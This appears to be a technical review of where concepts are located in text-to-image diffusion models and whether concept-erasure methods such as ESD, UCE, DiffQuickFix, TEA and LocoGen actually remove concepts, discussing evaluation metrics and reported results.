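# Where concepts live inside diffusion models, and whether erasure removes them

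## How a text-to-image diffusion model works and what concept erasure changes

A text-to-image diffusion model generates a picture from a written description. It starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the description at every step, until a picture is left. These models are trained on very large collections of captioned images from the internet, so they can draw things that someone may later wish they could not, such as nudes or pictures in the style of a living painter. Concept erasure means changing the model, or how images are sampled from it, so that it stops drawing one chosen concept but can still draw others. A concept is any object, style, character or kind of content that people can name and the model can draw.

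Interest in erasure grew around Stable Diffusion, whose code and weights are public. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that any user can switch off the safety filter that came with its first version. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was retrained on censored images, which took 150,000 GPU-hours, but it could still generate nudity. Erasure is attractive because it changes the weights themselves, so every copy of the edited model includes the change. It is much less clear whether the edit removes the concept from the model or only makes it harder to generate, and understanding why requires some knowledge of how the model works. The description below follows Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which most of the experiments used. Many newer models use a transformer instead of a U-Net.

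### From prompt to picture

Software first splits a prompt, such as "a church in the style of Van Gogh", into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text encoder, a network called CLIP that was trained to match images with captions, then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) counts 12 blocks in this encoder, each with a self-attention layer, which mixes information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network. Self-attention in the encoder gives each token information only from the tokens before it, so the vector for "Gogh" carries information about "church" but not the reverse.

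A latent diffusion model generates a compressed version of an image and then decodes it into pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses an image into a small grid of numbers, the latent, and a decoder that turns the grid back into an image. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a latent of 64 by 64 positions. Generation starts from a latent of pure noise. The denoising network, here a U-Net, takes the latent, the timestep number and the prompt vectors, and predicts the noise in the latent. The sampler subtracts part of that noise and the network runs again on the result, often 50 times in total. The decoder then turns the final latent into pixels in a single pass.

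The denoising network learned its trade from one loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

Each training step encodes a captioned image, adds known noise $\epsilon$ in an amount set by the timestep $t$, and penalises the squared difference between that noise and the network's prediction from the noisy latent $z_t$ and the caption vectors $c$. The loss contains no term for churches or for Van Gogh. The network learned about both only because this helped it predict noise in captioned images, so no part of it is labelled as holding either one.

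Basu and colleagues count 70 layers in the U-Net, of three kinds. Residual layers consist mainly of convolutions and work on each position of the latent together with its neighbours. Self-attention layers let every position draw on every other, so that the two towers of a church can match. Cross-attention layers bring in the prompt. At each position such a layer computes a query from the latent, and from each prompt vector $c$ it computes a key $k = W_k c$ and a value $v = W_v c$. Its output is

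$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ collect the queries, keys and values and $d$ is the length of a key. The layer compares the query with every key, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the average of the values under those weights. Where a steeple is forming, the key for "church" may take most of the weight, and the value for "church" then flows into that spot.

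Roughly, keys determine where a word acts and values what it contributes. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman et al., 2026) repeats an existing description of the values as a visual "what" pathway. Measurements in *ConceptSplit* (2025), a paper on teaching models new subjects, are consistent with this. Attention maps start scattered and narrow during denoising, but training that altered the keys left the maps noisy and disrupted, so the method trains only the values.

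*PIU* (2026) notes that conditioning reaches the latent only through the key and value projections, which explains why so many erasure methods operate there. But once an object such as a church has begun to form in the latent, the other layers continue to develop it without further input from the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues showed this in the ESD paper (early 2023) with two similar pictures of cars, only one of which had the word "car" in its prompt. The cross-attention layer they examined added car features only when the word was present, while the self-attention layer added them in both cases.

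### Guidance

Stable Diffusion exaggerates the effect of the prompt at every step, by a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, worked out. During training they drop the condition at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. When sampling, the network runs both ways and the sampler combines the two predictions:

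guided = uncond + s × (cond − uncond)

Here "cond" is the prediction with the prompt, "uncond" is the prediction with an empty prompt, and s is the guidance scale. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives the formula in this form. Other papers write it differently, which matters when comparing their settings. Ho and Salimans use (1 + w) × cond − w × uncond, so their w equals s − 1, as does the strength in Basu and colleagues' version.

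If uncond is 0.2 and cond is 0.5 for one number in the prediction, and s is 7.5, then guided = 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.45. The prompt shifted the prediction by 0.3, and guidance increased that shift to 2.25.

If an edit makes cond equal to uncond whenever the prompt names the concept, the difference is zero and the result is 0.2 for any s, so the prompt no longer steers the sampler. But the unconditional prediction is still 0.2, and it comes from a network that learned to denoise all sorts of pictures, including churches. An edit can also redirect the prompt. If "church" now acts like "building" and cond comes out at 0.3, guidance gives 0.95 and the sampler pushes towards buildings. We can't tell from either calculation what the network would do with a latent that already looks like a church.

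### What the erasure methods change

In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026), Sun, Yu and colleagues sort erasure methods into those that intervene during sampling, those that train the weights further, and those that solve for new weights directly. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (SLD, 2022) uses guidance to push each sampling step away from unwanted content and leaves the weights unchanged. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can leave out this guidance.

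ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, is the method of Gandikota and colleagues' ESD paper and builds the push into the weights. The aim is to make an image less probable the more strongly the original model links it with the concept:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

where $\theta^*$ is the frozen original model, $\theta$ the model in training and $\eta$ the strength. Taking the gradient of the logarithm and rewriting it as noise predictions gives the training target:

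target = uncond − $\eta$ × (cond − uncond)

Both predictions on the right come from the frozen original model, with the concept's name as the prompt for "cond". The loss, which *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes out in full, is the squared distance between this target and what the model in training predicts for the same prompt. ESD needs only the concept's name and no pictures, because the model in training generates the half-denoised images itself. With the numbers from above and $\eta$ = 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. If uncond stays at 0.2, guidance at 7.5 then yields −2.05. The prompt now pushes away from the concept, whereas a blank prompt would only remove the pull toward it. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for erasure, therefore slightly understates the effect when it summarizes ESD as remapping the concept to a blank prompt.

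ESD has two variants. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains the U-Net weights outside them. When the target was Van Gogh, ESD-x mainly affected prompts that named him, while ESD-u also removed traces of his style from other artists' styles. Gandikota and colleagues therefore recommend ESD-x for named styles and ESD-u for content that can appear even when the prompt doesn't name it. In their tests with nudity, raising the erasure strength $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of cases erased from 83 to 92 percent, but it also increased the loss in recognisability of ordinary objects from 7 to 34 percent.

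UCE, from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, does without training. It replaces the key and value matrices of cross-attention with the matrices $W$ that minimise

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \|W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^{*}\|_2^2 \;+\; \sum_{c_j \in P} \|W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\|_2^2$$

$E$ holds the concepts to erase, each with a stand-in $c_i^*$, and $P$ the concepts to preserve. For a painter the stand-in is "art", for nudity the empty prompt. The first sum makes the painter's name produce the keys and values that "art" used to produce, and the second holds the other concepts where they were. Because the expression is quadratic in $W$, its minimum has an exact formula, and the edit takes less than a minute. (The UCE paper describes ESD-u as training only cross-attention, which is the wrong way round.)

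RECE builds on UCE. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that some text embeddings still produce the concept after a UCE edit. RECE finds these embeddings and erases them too, over several rounds, with a penalty that limits damage to everything else. The procedure takes about three seconds. *MACE* (2024) is designed to erase many concepts at once. It trains one LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the weight matrices, for each concept and fuses the adapters in closed form. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) reports that this works for up to 100 concepts.

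Three more methods alter the denoising network more aggressively. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested all of them on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* Gradient ascent trains the network to increase its ordinary training loss on 500 pictures of the concept, which makes it worse at denoising them. Lu and colleagues stopped after at most 60 steps because longer runs ruin the model in general. Task Vector first trains the U-Net to draw the concept better, then applies the resulting weight change in the opposite direction, scaled by 1.75 in that study. STEREO searches for prompts that revive the concept, then trains the model against them.

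ESD-x, UCE and RECE are still standard points of comparison, for instance in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), but their settings vary between papers. The original ESD paper trained for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, Lu and colleagues for 200 steps at twice that rate, and the 2026 comparison for 200 steps at ten times that rate. Two results for "ESD-x" may therefore come from edits of different strengths.

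### Storage, control and capacity

Papers on erasure tend to conflate three questions about a concept such as Van Gogh's brushwork. The first is about storage, or which weights hold what the brushwork looks like. The second is about control, or which component one can change to make it appear or vanish. The third is about capacity, or whether the model can still produce it by any route. A component can control the brushwork without storing it, and disabling that component may not stop the model from producing the brushwork another way.

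Changing the key and value matrices can certainly change what the model draws. Sun and colleagues tried three changes to these matrices while generating a cat. Halving the weights made almost no difference. Applying the same small rotation to all the weight vectors in a layer changed what the picture showed, and rotating each vector independently destroyed image quality. They conclude that the direction of the vectors carries a concept's meaning and their length hardly matters. This was what they call a toy experiment, on one concept, and it is better evidence that the matrices control the output than that they store the concept. Even if the residual layers stored everything about how cats look, rotated key and value matrices would still deliver the wrong word to those layers, and the cat would still disappear.

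*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) gives a practical reason for editing cross-attention. Concept representations are distributed, and editing all the parameters is usually infeasible, so working methods edit only a few matrices. Cross-attention is a convenient place to do this, but that is poor evidence that the concept is located there. The same caution applies to the word "stored" in Basu and colleagues' work. They corrupt the prompt, restore the clean activations of one layer and check whether the concept comes back. If it does, that layer can control whether the concept appears, but the knowledge may or may not be stored there.

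Whether a model can still generate an erased concept needs to be tested separately from whether it does so when given the concept's name. UCE doesn't change any residual or self-attention weights, so a model edited with it may keep that ability. Gong and colleagues found that a UCE-edited model drew landscapes and other unrelated scenes when asked for nudity by name, but could still produce nudity from other text embeddings.

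After erasure, a model may produce an unrelated scene for the prompt "church". That image doesn't show whether the model has lost the concept of a church or only stopped connecting it with the word. Lu and colleagues call the first mechanism destruction and the second avoidance. Either would be expected to produce an unrelated scene because, as they observe, a diffusion model returns a coherent image even when the prompt is a random string of letters.

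### How software decides that a concept is present

These experiments produce thousands of pictures, which researchers evaluate mostly with software. The most common measure is the CLIP score. CLIP turns images and text into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between an image's vector and a text's vector, usually times 100. Lu and colleagues compare each picture with a phrase such as "a picture of a garbage truck". For objects they also use a ResNet-50 classifier, which assigns labels from a fixed list, and count a hit when the top label is the erased concept.

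CLIP scores have no natural zero and fall within a narrow range. When Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues tested models on captions of everyday photographs from the COCO collection, unedited Stable Diffusion scored 31.32 and a UCE model with 100 artists erased scored 30.08. With 500 artists erased, the score fell to 21.06 and image quality collapsed, so a difference of about ten points can separate a working model from a ruined one. Scores also can't be compared directly between papers. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 31.33 on COCO captions in Gong and colleagues' table but 0.1592 in the ESD paper, which is about half as much even after multiplying by 100.

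CLIP scores and classifier results can also conflict for the same images. Lu and colleagues tested the erasure of ten objects and three painters, prompting each erased model with the name of the concept it was supposed to have lost. They used the classifier only for the objects. For comparison, images from the unedited model score about 30 on CLIP, and the classifier recognises 78 percent of the object images.

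| Method | CLIP score | Classifier accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 0.6 |
| Task Vector | 23.1 | 2.2 |
| UCE | 22.4 | 4.4 |
| RECE | 21.2 | 4.0 |
| ESD-x | 21.1 | 3.6 |
| ESD-u | 20.9 | 1.0 |
| STEREO | 19.6 | 0.0 |

Gradient ascent is the least thorough of the seven methods by CLIP score, but second only to STEREO by the classifier. This is probably because gradient ascent tends to replace the concept with something similar, which still partly matches the phrase under CLIP but doesn't count when only the classifier's top choice is scored. The differences in CLIP score are also small compared with the variation across runs. For UCE, Lu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 5.2 points.

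Classifiers can also measure erasure poorly. In the ESD paper's test of ten object classes, the classifier recognised a cassette player in only 15.6 percent of the pictures that the unedited model drew for that prompt. The figure fell to 0.6 percent after erasure, but it started so low that the drop is weak evidence. The fall for French horns, from 99.6 to 0.4 percent, is much more convincing. Churches fell only from 73.8 to 54.2 percent, because the edit sometimes removed the crosses but left the rest of the building. A single label per image cannot record that kind of partial erasure. Accuracy on the nine classes that each edit should have spared also dropped, from 78.2 to 63.2 percent on average, so some of the apparent erasure may be general damage to the model.

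Style erasure is harder still to measure, because there is no agreed fact about whether a picture is in the manner of Van Gogh. For the three painters, Lu and colleagues used CLIP similarity in place of a style classifier, so their second measure was not independent of their first. In the ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues instead asked 13 participants to rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture was by the same artist as five real works. Genuine works by that artist averaged only 3.85. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly above the 3.16 for real works by a similar artist. The average fell to 1.12 with ESD-x, which is a clear reduction, and to 2.00 with SLD, which is a weaker one.

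Researchers usually measure nudity with NudeNet, a detector that marks body parts. Gandikota and colleagues found by hand that it gives more false alarms for one of its categories than for the others. Its totals also depend heavily on its settings. On the same 4,703 test prompts and the same Stable Diffusion 1.4, the ESD paper counts 796 images with exposed body parts, while Gong and colleagues count 646 body parts at a detection threshold of 0.6. Each counted image must contain at least one detected part, so under equal settings the number of images could not exceed the number of parts. Comparing counts from different papers is therefore not meaningful, though a before-and-after comparison with one detector at one threshold still is.

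## What the text encoder contributes to a concept

Editing the text encoder can remove Van Gogh's style from generated images without changing any of the weights that turn prompt vectors into images. This makes the encoder a convenient place to erase a concept. The encoder might also store part of what the concept looks like, since CLIP learned from images as well as captions. The main evidence for that idea comes from an experiment by Basu and colleagues.

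### How causal tracing works

Researchers had already used causal tracing to look for facts in language models, and Basu and colleagues adapted it to Stable Diffusion 1.4, which a follow-up paper calls 1.5. With the prompt "an airplane in the style of Van Gogh", the steps are:

1. In the clean run, the model draws the prompt as usual and the experimenters save the output of every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the word embeddings of "Van Gogh", the vectors that represent these tokens before the encoder's first layer. The picture loses the style.
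3. In the restored run, the embeddings stay corrupted, but at one layer the experimenters put back the activations from the clean run. The rest of the model continues from there. They repeat this for each layer, and in the encoder also for individual tokens.
4. They compute the CLIP score between each restored picture and the original caption.

The effect of a layer is the difference between two scores:

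effect = |CLIP(restored image, caption) − CLIP(corrupted image, caption)|

The score of the corrupted image is the same for every layer, so Basu and colleagues rank the layers by the score of the restored image alone. To set a cut-off, they asked people to judge the restored images for ten prompts per kind of concept. They used the lowest average score among the layers that passed as the cut-off for the full set, and they call a layer that reaches it a causal state.

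A high score means that the clean output of one layer was enough for the rest of the model to generate the concept. But the rest of the model still had all its weights intact, so that layer may control the concept without storing it.

### One causal state in early Stable Diffusion

Basu and colleagues tested the encoder's 24 layers, two in each block, with 168 captions about objects in various locations, 560 naming a style, 560 naming a colour and 56 about animals doing something. They didn't focus on viewpoint or the number of objects, because the unedited model often got those wrong.

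All four kinds of concept had the same single causal state in the text encoder, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject. In the airplane prompt that token is "Gogh". Restoring later self-attention layers at the same token did not bring the concept back. This location was a surprise, because similar experiments on language models had pointed to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network. In the U-Net, by contrast, the same method found causal states in many layers.

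The position probably follows from CLIP's one-way attention, because "Gogh" is the first token at which both halves of the name are available. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026), a paper on an erasure method, draws a similar conclusion from CLIP's attention maps, which suggest that an explicitly named concept is concentrated near its last token. The first self-attention layer is also the first that can combine tokens. Since it matters equally for bananas, Monet, the colour blue and running, it seems more likely to do early processing of words in general than to store what each concept looks like.

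### DiffQuickFix

Basu and colleagues turned the finding into an erasure method, DiffQuickFix. A self-attention layer has four weight matrices: three compute queries, keys and values, and the fourth, $W_{out}$, transforms the result of the attention step. DiffQuickFix changes only $W_{out}$ in the first self-attention layer. It uses pairs of captions, such as "Van Gogh" and "painting", and replaces the original matrix, $W^{\text{old}}$, with the matrix $W$ that minimises

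$$\lambda\,\|W - W^{\text{old}}\|^2 \;+\; \sum_i \|W k_i - v_i\|^2$$

Here $k_i$ is the vector that arrives at the matrix for the last token of the concept to erase, $v_i$ is what the original matrix produces for the replacement, and $\lambda$ penalises changes to the weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives the new matrix directly:

$$W = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^T + \lambda W^{\text{old}}\Big)\Big(\sum_i k_i k_i^T + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

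An example with single numbers shows the effect of $\lambda$. Suppose the old weight is 1 and $k$ is 2, so the old output is 2, and the replacement's output is 1. With $\lambda$ = 0, the new weight is 0.5 and the new output is 1, the same as the replacement's. With $\lambda$ = 4, the new weight is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75 and the new output is 1.5, halfway between the old output and the replacement's.

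The edit takes less than a second, and Basu and colleagues report that it is 1,000 times faster than methods that train the U-Net. After they erased R2D2, the model drew generic robots. When they applied the same formula to later self-attention layers, the pictures hardly changed. Erasing 50 artists at once lowered the average CLIP score between the pictures and the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. When they erased each of ten concepts in turn, the scores for the other nine stayed essentially the same.

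DiffQuickFix can also update facts. For "the President of the United States", the original model drew Donald Trump, and the edited one drew Joe Biden. The CLIP score for a caption with Biden's name rose from 0.22 to 0.29, while the score for one with Trump's name fell from 0.28 to 0.23. The edit used no pictures of Biden. The U-Net could already draw him, and the new weights only changed which man the phrase referred to.

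The edit fails on some prompts that don't name the concept. The formula doesn't change the output for an input orthogonal to every $k_i$, so the edit mainly affects inputs similar to the ones it was built from. "Starry Night painting", which shares no token with "Van Gogh", still produced his style after the edit. When Basu and colleagues replaced "Eiffel Tower" with "Taj Mahal", the tower still appeared in pictures of Parisian scenery. They conclude that the concepts remain in the U-Net.

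### Newer models have no single site

Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a larger CLIP encoder with 46 layers, but the causal state is in the same place. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, however, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found no single causal state in the encoders of SDXL, which combines two versions of CLIP, or of DeepFloyd, which uses T5, a text encoder trained only on text. They think such a state arises only when a CLIP encoder is used alone. They then studied the cross-attention layers of the U-Net, where their results were more consistent across models.

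*Uni-AdaVD* offers a possible reason for T5. In Flux, every T5 token receives information from all the others, which spreads a concept over the whole sequence. Restoring one layer at one token would then recover only a small part of the concept. This can't explain SDXL, because both of its encoders are CLIP models. The obstacle in SDXL may be the second encoder. If the experimenters restore a layer in one encoder while the other still works from a corrupted prompt, the denoising network receives conflicting vectors.

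In either case, causal tracing may have found no site because of a limit of the method. It restores one layer at a time, so it can easily miss information that travels along several paths. The text encoders of SDXL and DeepFloyd could still matter as much for a concept as the one in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### What happens between the first layer and the last

Causal tracing picks out one early layer, but the denoising network receives only the output of the last one. Toker and colleagues (2024) developed the Diffusion Lens, which generates an image from each intermediate encoder layer by passing that layer's output to the denoising network. According to the summary by Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, early layers yield a "bag of concepts", with partial features of objects and styles, and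 the correct relationships between them emerge only in later layers.

These pictures need careful interpretation because the denoising network learned to use the final layer's output. If an early layer yields a poor picture, the information may be missing or present in a form that the denoising network can't use yet.

Lee and colleagues also tested what happens when an edit disturbs the early features. When they used DiffQuickFix to erase nudity, the nudity rate on a subset of the I2P benchmark fell from 24.81 to 7.09 percent, but the CLIP score on 1,000 ordinary COCO captions also fell, from 0.310 to 0.273. When they instead trained the first block to turn the concept into random vectors, the nudity rate fell to 0.75 percent, but the COCO score dropped to 0.187, which means the model had largely stopped following prompts. The first block apparently computes features that many concepts share.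 DiffQuickFix did much less damage in its original tests, which involved named styles and objects. Lee and colleagues think nudity is harder because it depends on a combination of cues.

Their own method, HiRM, separates the place of the edit from its goal. It trains only the weights of the first block, but measures success at the output of the last:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|h_t^{(L)} - c\,\hat{r}_t\big\|^2$$

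where $T$ is the number of tokens, $h_t^{(L)}$ is the final vector for token $t$, $\hat{r}_t$ is a random direction and $c$ sets the strength. A variant replaces the random direction with the vector of a broader category, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh". Weights in the first block are thus sufficient to change a concept's final meaning, but the training signal has to come from a layer where that meaning is complete.

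### Training more of the encoder

Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, reached a different conclusion about where the encoder stores knowledge. They froze the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained all the encoder's feed-forward layers and its last self-attention layer to increase the ordinary diffusion loss on four real pictures of a concept. Training took seven to eight seconds.

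After "Eiffel Tower" was erased, the model drew other towers. The CLIP score for the Eiffel Tower fell from 0.256 to 0.212, and the score for Tokyo Tower only from 0.283 to 0.262. Bananas took more training to erase than Snoopy, and erasure failed for churches and parachutes. Fuchi and Takagi suspect that "church" covers too large a region of the encoder's vector space for a small change to remove.

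They then tried to erase Snoopy by training different layers. Training only the first self-attention layer did not erase him, whether they changed $W_{out}$ alone or all four matrices. Training only the feed-forward layers erased him by the end of the fifth epoch. They infer that the encoder's knowledge is mainly in the feed-forward layers.

This seems to contradict Basu and colleagues, who erased Snoopy by changing only $W_{out}$ in the first self-attention layer. But Fuchi and Takagi took a few small training steps, whereas Basu and colleagues' method, DiffQuickFix, directly computes the weights that map one vector onto another. Whether changing a matrix erases a concept can therefore depend on how the matrix is changed. Both papers infer where knowledge is from where an edit works, so their conclusions depend heavily on the kind of edit they used.

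A more recent method, *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026), doesn't require choosing a layer. It trains the encoder on pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether they contain the concept. A second network, the discriminator, learns to identify which kind of prompt a token's vector came from, and the encoder learns to prevent this. Another loss keeps the vectors of the harmless prompts close to their original values. Training takes about five seconds and doesn't change the denoising network.

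Farashah and colleagues also derive a bound on how often the concept can still appear:

$$R_c \le R_{\neg c} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}}$$

$R_c$ is the probability that the edited model draws the concept for prompts that ask for it, and $R_{\neg c}$ is the same probability for prompts that don't. $d_{\mathcal{H}}$ measures how well the best classifier in a given family can separate the two groups of prompts by their vectors. If that classifier flags 60 percent of the concept prompts and 50 percent of the others, $d_{\mathcal{H}}$ is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The model can then draw the concept at most 10 percentage points more often for prompts that ask for it than for the others.

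The proof relies on a function $h^*(z)$, the probability that the denoising network generates the concept when it receives the vectors $z$. That network is frozen during training, so $h^*$ does not change, and any vectors that produced the concept before the edit still produce it afterwards. The bound holds because the edited encoder no longer turns the relevant prompts into such vectors. The bound covers only prompts like those in the two groups, and Farashah and colleagues leave open whether the erasure survives further training.

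TEA blocks prompts well. On three sets of prompts designed to get past nudity filters, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity in 92.58 percent of cases on average, compared with 43.36 percent for UCE, 32.62 percent for ESD and 1.14 percent for TEA. The full results only partly support Farashah and colleagues' claim that erasure in the text encoder is more robust. Safe-CLIP, which also edits the encoder, still produced nudity in 55.96 percent of cases, while GLoCE, which adds modules to the denoising network, did so in only 3.10 percent.

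Erasing Van Gogh's style with either TEA or ESD changed the pictures for his name by 0.40 on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance. TEA changed the pictures for other artists less, by 0.18 compared with 0.26 for ESD. After TEA erased ten celebrities at once, a detector recognised them in fewer than 1 percent of pictures. The detector still recognised the celebrities that TEA was meant to spare in 82.6 percent of their pictures, down from 89.8 percent in the original model.

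TEA also works on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which includes T5. It cut that model's average on the three prompt sets from 42.79 to 7.49 percent. So an encoder edit only requires that the prompt pass through the encoder. It doesn't depend on the single causal state that Basu and colleagues found in older models.

Farashah and colleagues also applied a linear classifier to each layer of the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4. In the original encoder, it could separate prompts with the concept from prompts without it at every layer. This is compatible with the single causal state, since a layer can contain information about the concept even if restoring that layer alone doesn't bring the concept back. But the classifier may only be detecting that the prompts contain different words, so its success is little evidence that the encoder represents what things look like.

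### Does the encoder hold the picture?

Restoring the original text encoder to a model with an edited one can't show where the model stores its visual knowledge of a concept. If the edit changed nothing else, this restores the original model exactly, so the concept must return. But any visual knowledge in the original encoder would return along with the access to the denoising network, so the test can't separate the two.

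Moving the edited encoder into a different model is a more useful test. Lee and colleagues put a HiRM encoder into Flux, and Farashah and colleagues moved the encoders they had trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 into a version of the same model. The erasure carried over without further training. Nobody had edited Flux's denoising network, so it could still draw the concept, but the edited encoder's prompt vectors were enough to keep it from doing so. The encoder therefore controls whether a prompt brings out the concept, even when the denoising network can still draw it.

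Models that use T5 provide the strongest argument that most visual information about a concept is stored outside the text encoder. T5 has never processed an image, yet DeepFloyd uses it to draw objects and styles. T5 may well encode that bananas are yellow and curved, because people write such things down. It can't have learned from text how Van Gogh's paint looks up close, so DeepFloyd's denoising network must supply that. CLIP is a harder case because it was trained to match captions with images, so its vector for "R2D2" could include visual details that no caption mentions, such as the white and blue dome.

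One could test what the text encoder contributes by training a denoising network on a dataset with no pictures of R2D2, using a CLIP encoder that did learn from such pictures. If the model drew a recognisable R2D2 from the name alone, the encoder must have supplied his appearance. A second model using T5, which learned only from text, would show how much of this is possible from verbal descriptions. Causal tracing can't replace this experiment because it uses a denoising network that has already learned from pictures of the concept.

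## Which layers of the denoising network carry a concept

The denoising network has to supply any part of a concept's appearance that the text encoder doesn't. Basu and colleagues list 70 layers in the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4: 22 residual, 16 self-attention, 16 cross-attention and 16 feed-forward. The feed-forward layers process each position of the latent separately. Of the 70 layers, 26 are in the downward part of the network, which shrinks the latent in stages, 5 are in the middle, and 39 are in the upward part, which enlarges the latent again.

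Researchers have searched these layers in two main ways, with results that seem to conflict. Causal tracing suggests that cross-attention layers hardly matter, whereas a later method removes a style or an object by changing the input to just two of them.

### Restoring one layer at a time

Causal tracing works the same way in the U-Net as in the text encoder, except that experimenters have to restore the layer's clean activations at every timestep. Basu and colleagues found many causal layers in the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and these layers differed between kinds of concept.

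Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back a style such as Monet's, but not objects, colours or actions. A residual layer in the second stage of the downward part brought back objects. A feed-forward layer in the same stage brought back colours, while the feed-forward layer in the middle of the network mostly failed to. Restoring a cross-attention layer usually had no effect. The exception was the middle one, which brought back actions, such as a giraffe eating, but no other kind of concept. Causal layers were most concentrated in the upward part of the network.

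In a further test, Basu and colleagues replaced the whole prompt with random noise in every cross-attention layer after the restored one. When they restored the residual layer from the second downward stage, the requested object still appeared in their example pictures. The later layers received no usable text, so the restored activations must have carried enough information for them to draw the object.

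This result doesn't show that the residual layer's weights store what an apple looks like. The restored activations come from a clean run in which all 70 layers worked normally. Well into that run, the latent already contains a rough apple, and a residual layer's activations probably describe it in some detail. Copying them into the corrupted run may therefore transfer part of a picture, which the other layers then finish. This would also help explain why residual layers do well in the test and cross-attention layers do badly, since a cross-attention layer only adds information from the prompt to the picture in progress.

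Basu and colleagues (2024) give two reasons why editing a concept in the U-Net is difficult. If any one of many layers can bring the concept back, an edit may have to change all of them. The layers also contain non-linear steps, so no exact formula gives the new weights, although one exists for a single matrix.

The same paper extends the tracing to newer models. Causal layers are common in Stable Diffusion 2.1 but make up only about 5 percent of the layers in SDXL. DeepFloyd has no strong causal layer in its U-Net, although it can draw objects and styles. As in the text encoder, restoring one layer at a time may miss information that is spread over several.

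### Giving a few layers a different prompt

Basu and colleagues developed LocoGen to find control points in models where causal tracing finds none. LocoGen relies on the U-Net receiving the prompt separately in each cross-attention layer. These layers normally all receive the same prompt vectors, but an experimenter can send different vectors to some of them.

To find the layers that control Van Gogh's style, LocoGen gives a window of a few adjacent layers the prompt "a painting" and gives the other layers the prompt "a house in the style of Van Gogh". It generates images for a set of such prompts and computes their average CLIP score with the original prompts, then shifts the window by one layer and repeats. Changing the prompt in the window with the lowest score removes the style best. For a fact, such as who is president, the layers in the window receive the correct name, and the best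 window is the one with the highest score for that name.

LocoGen uses the smallest window that brings the score past a threshold. For Van Gogh's style in Stable Diffusion 1.5, enlarging the window beyond two layers brought little further change. Searching only adjacent layers greatly reduces the number of candidates. With 16 layers and a window of two, there are 15 candidates instead of 120. With SDXL's 70 cross-attention layers and a window of five, there are 66 instead of about 12 million. However, LocoGen can't locate a concept if the layers that control it are far apart.

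The table gives the first layer of the best window for each model. OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on images from Midjourney.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts | Layers in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| SDXL | 45 | 15 | 45 | 3 or 5 |
| DeepFloyd | 12 for Van Gogh, 16 for Monet | depends on prompt | 6 for the British monarch, 12 for the US president | 3 |

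Some window sizes are uncertain because the paper reports them inconsistently. Its appendix gives three layers for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and five for SDXL. The main text gives two layers for style in Stable Diffusion 2.1. For SDXL, it gives three each for style and facts, and five for objects. A figure caption also gives three layers for style in SDXL, but it gives five for facts. Even the largest of these windows covers only 5 of SDXL's 70 cross-attention layers.

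The layer numbers are also ambiguous. The appendix numbers the key matrix and the value matrix of each layer separately, from 0 to 31 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but elsewhere it counts 16 layers. If "layer 8" is the eighth cross-attention layer, style is controlled at the start of the upward part, but if it is number 8 in the list of matrices, style is controlled in the downward part. The finding that a small window is enough holds under either reading, but whether these locations match those from causal tracing depends on which reading is correct.

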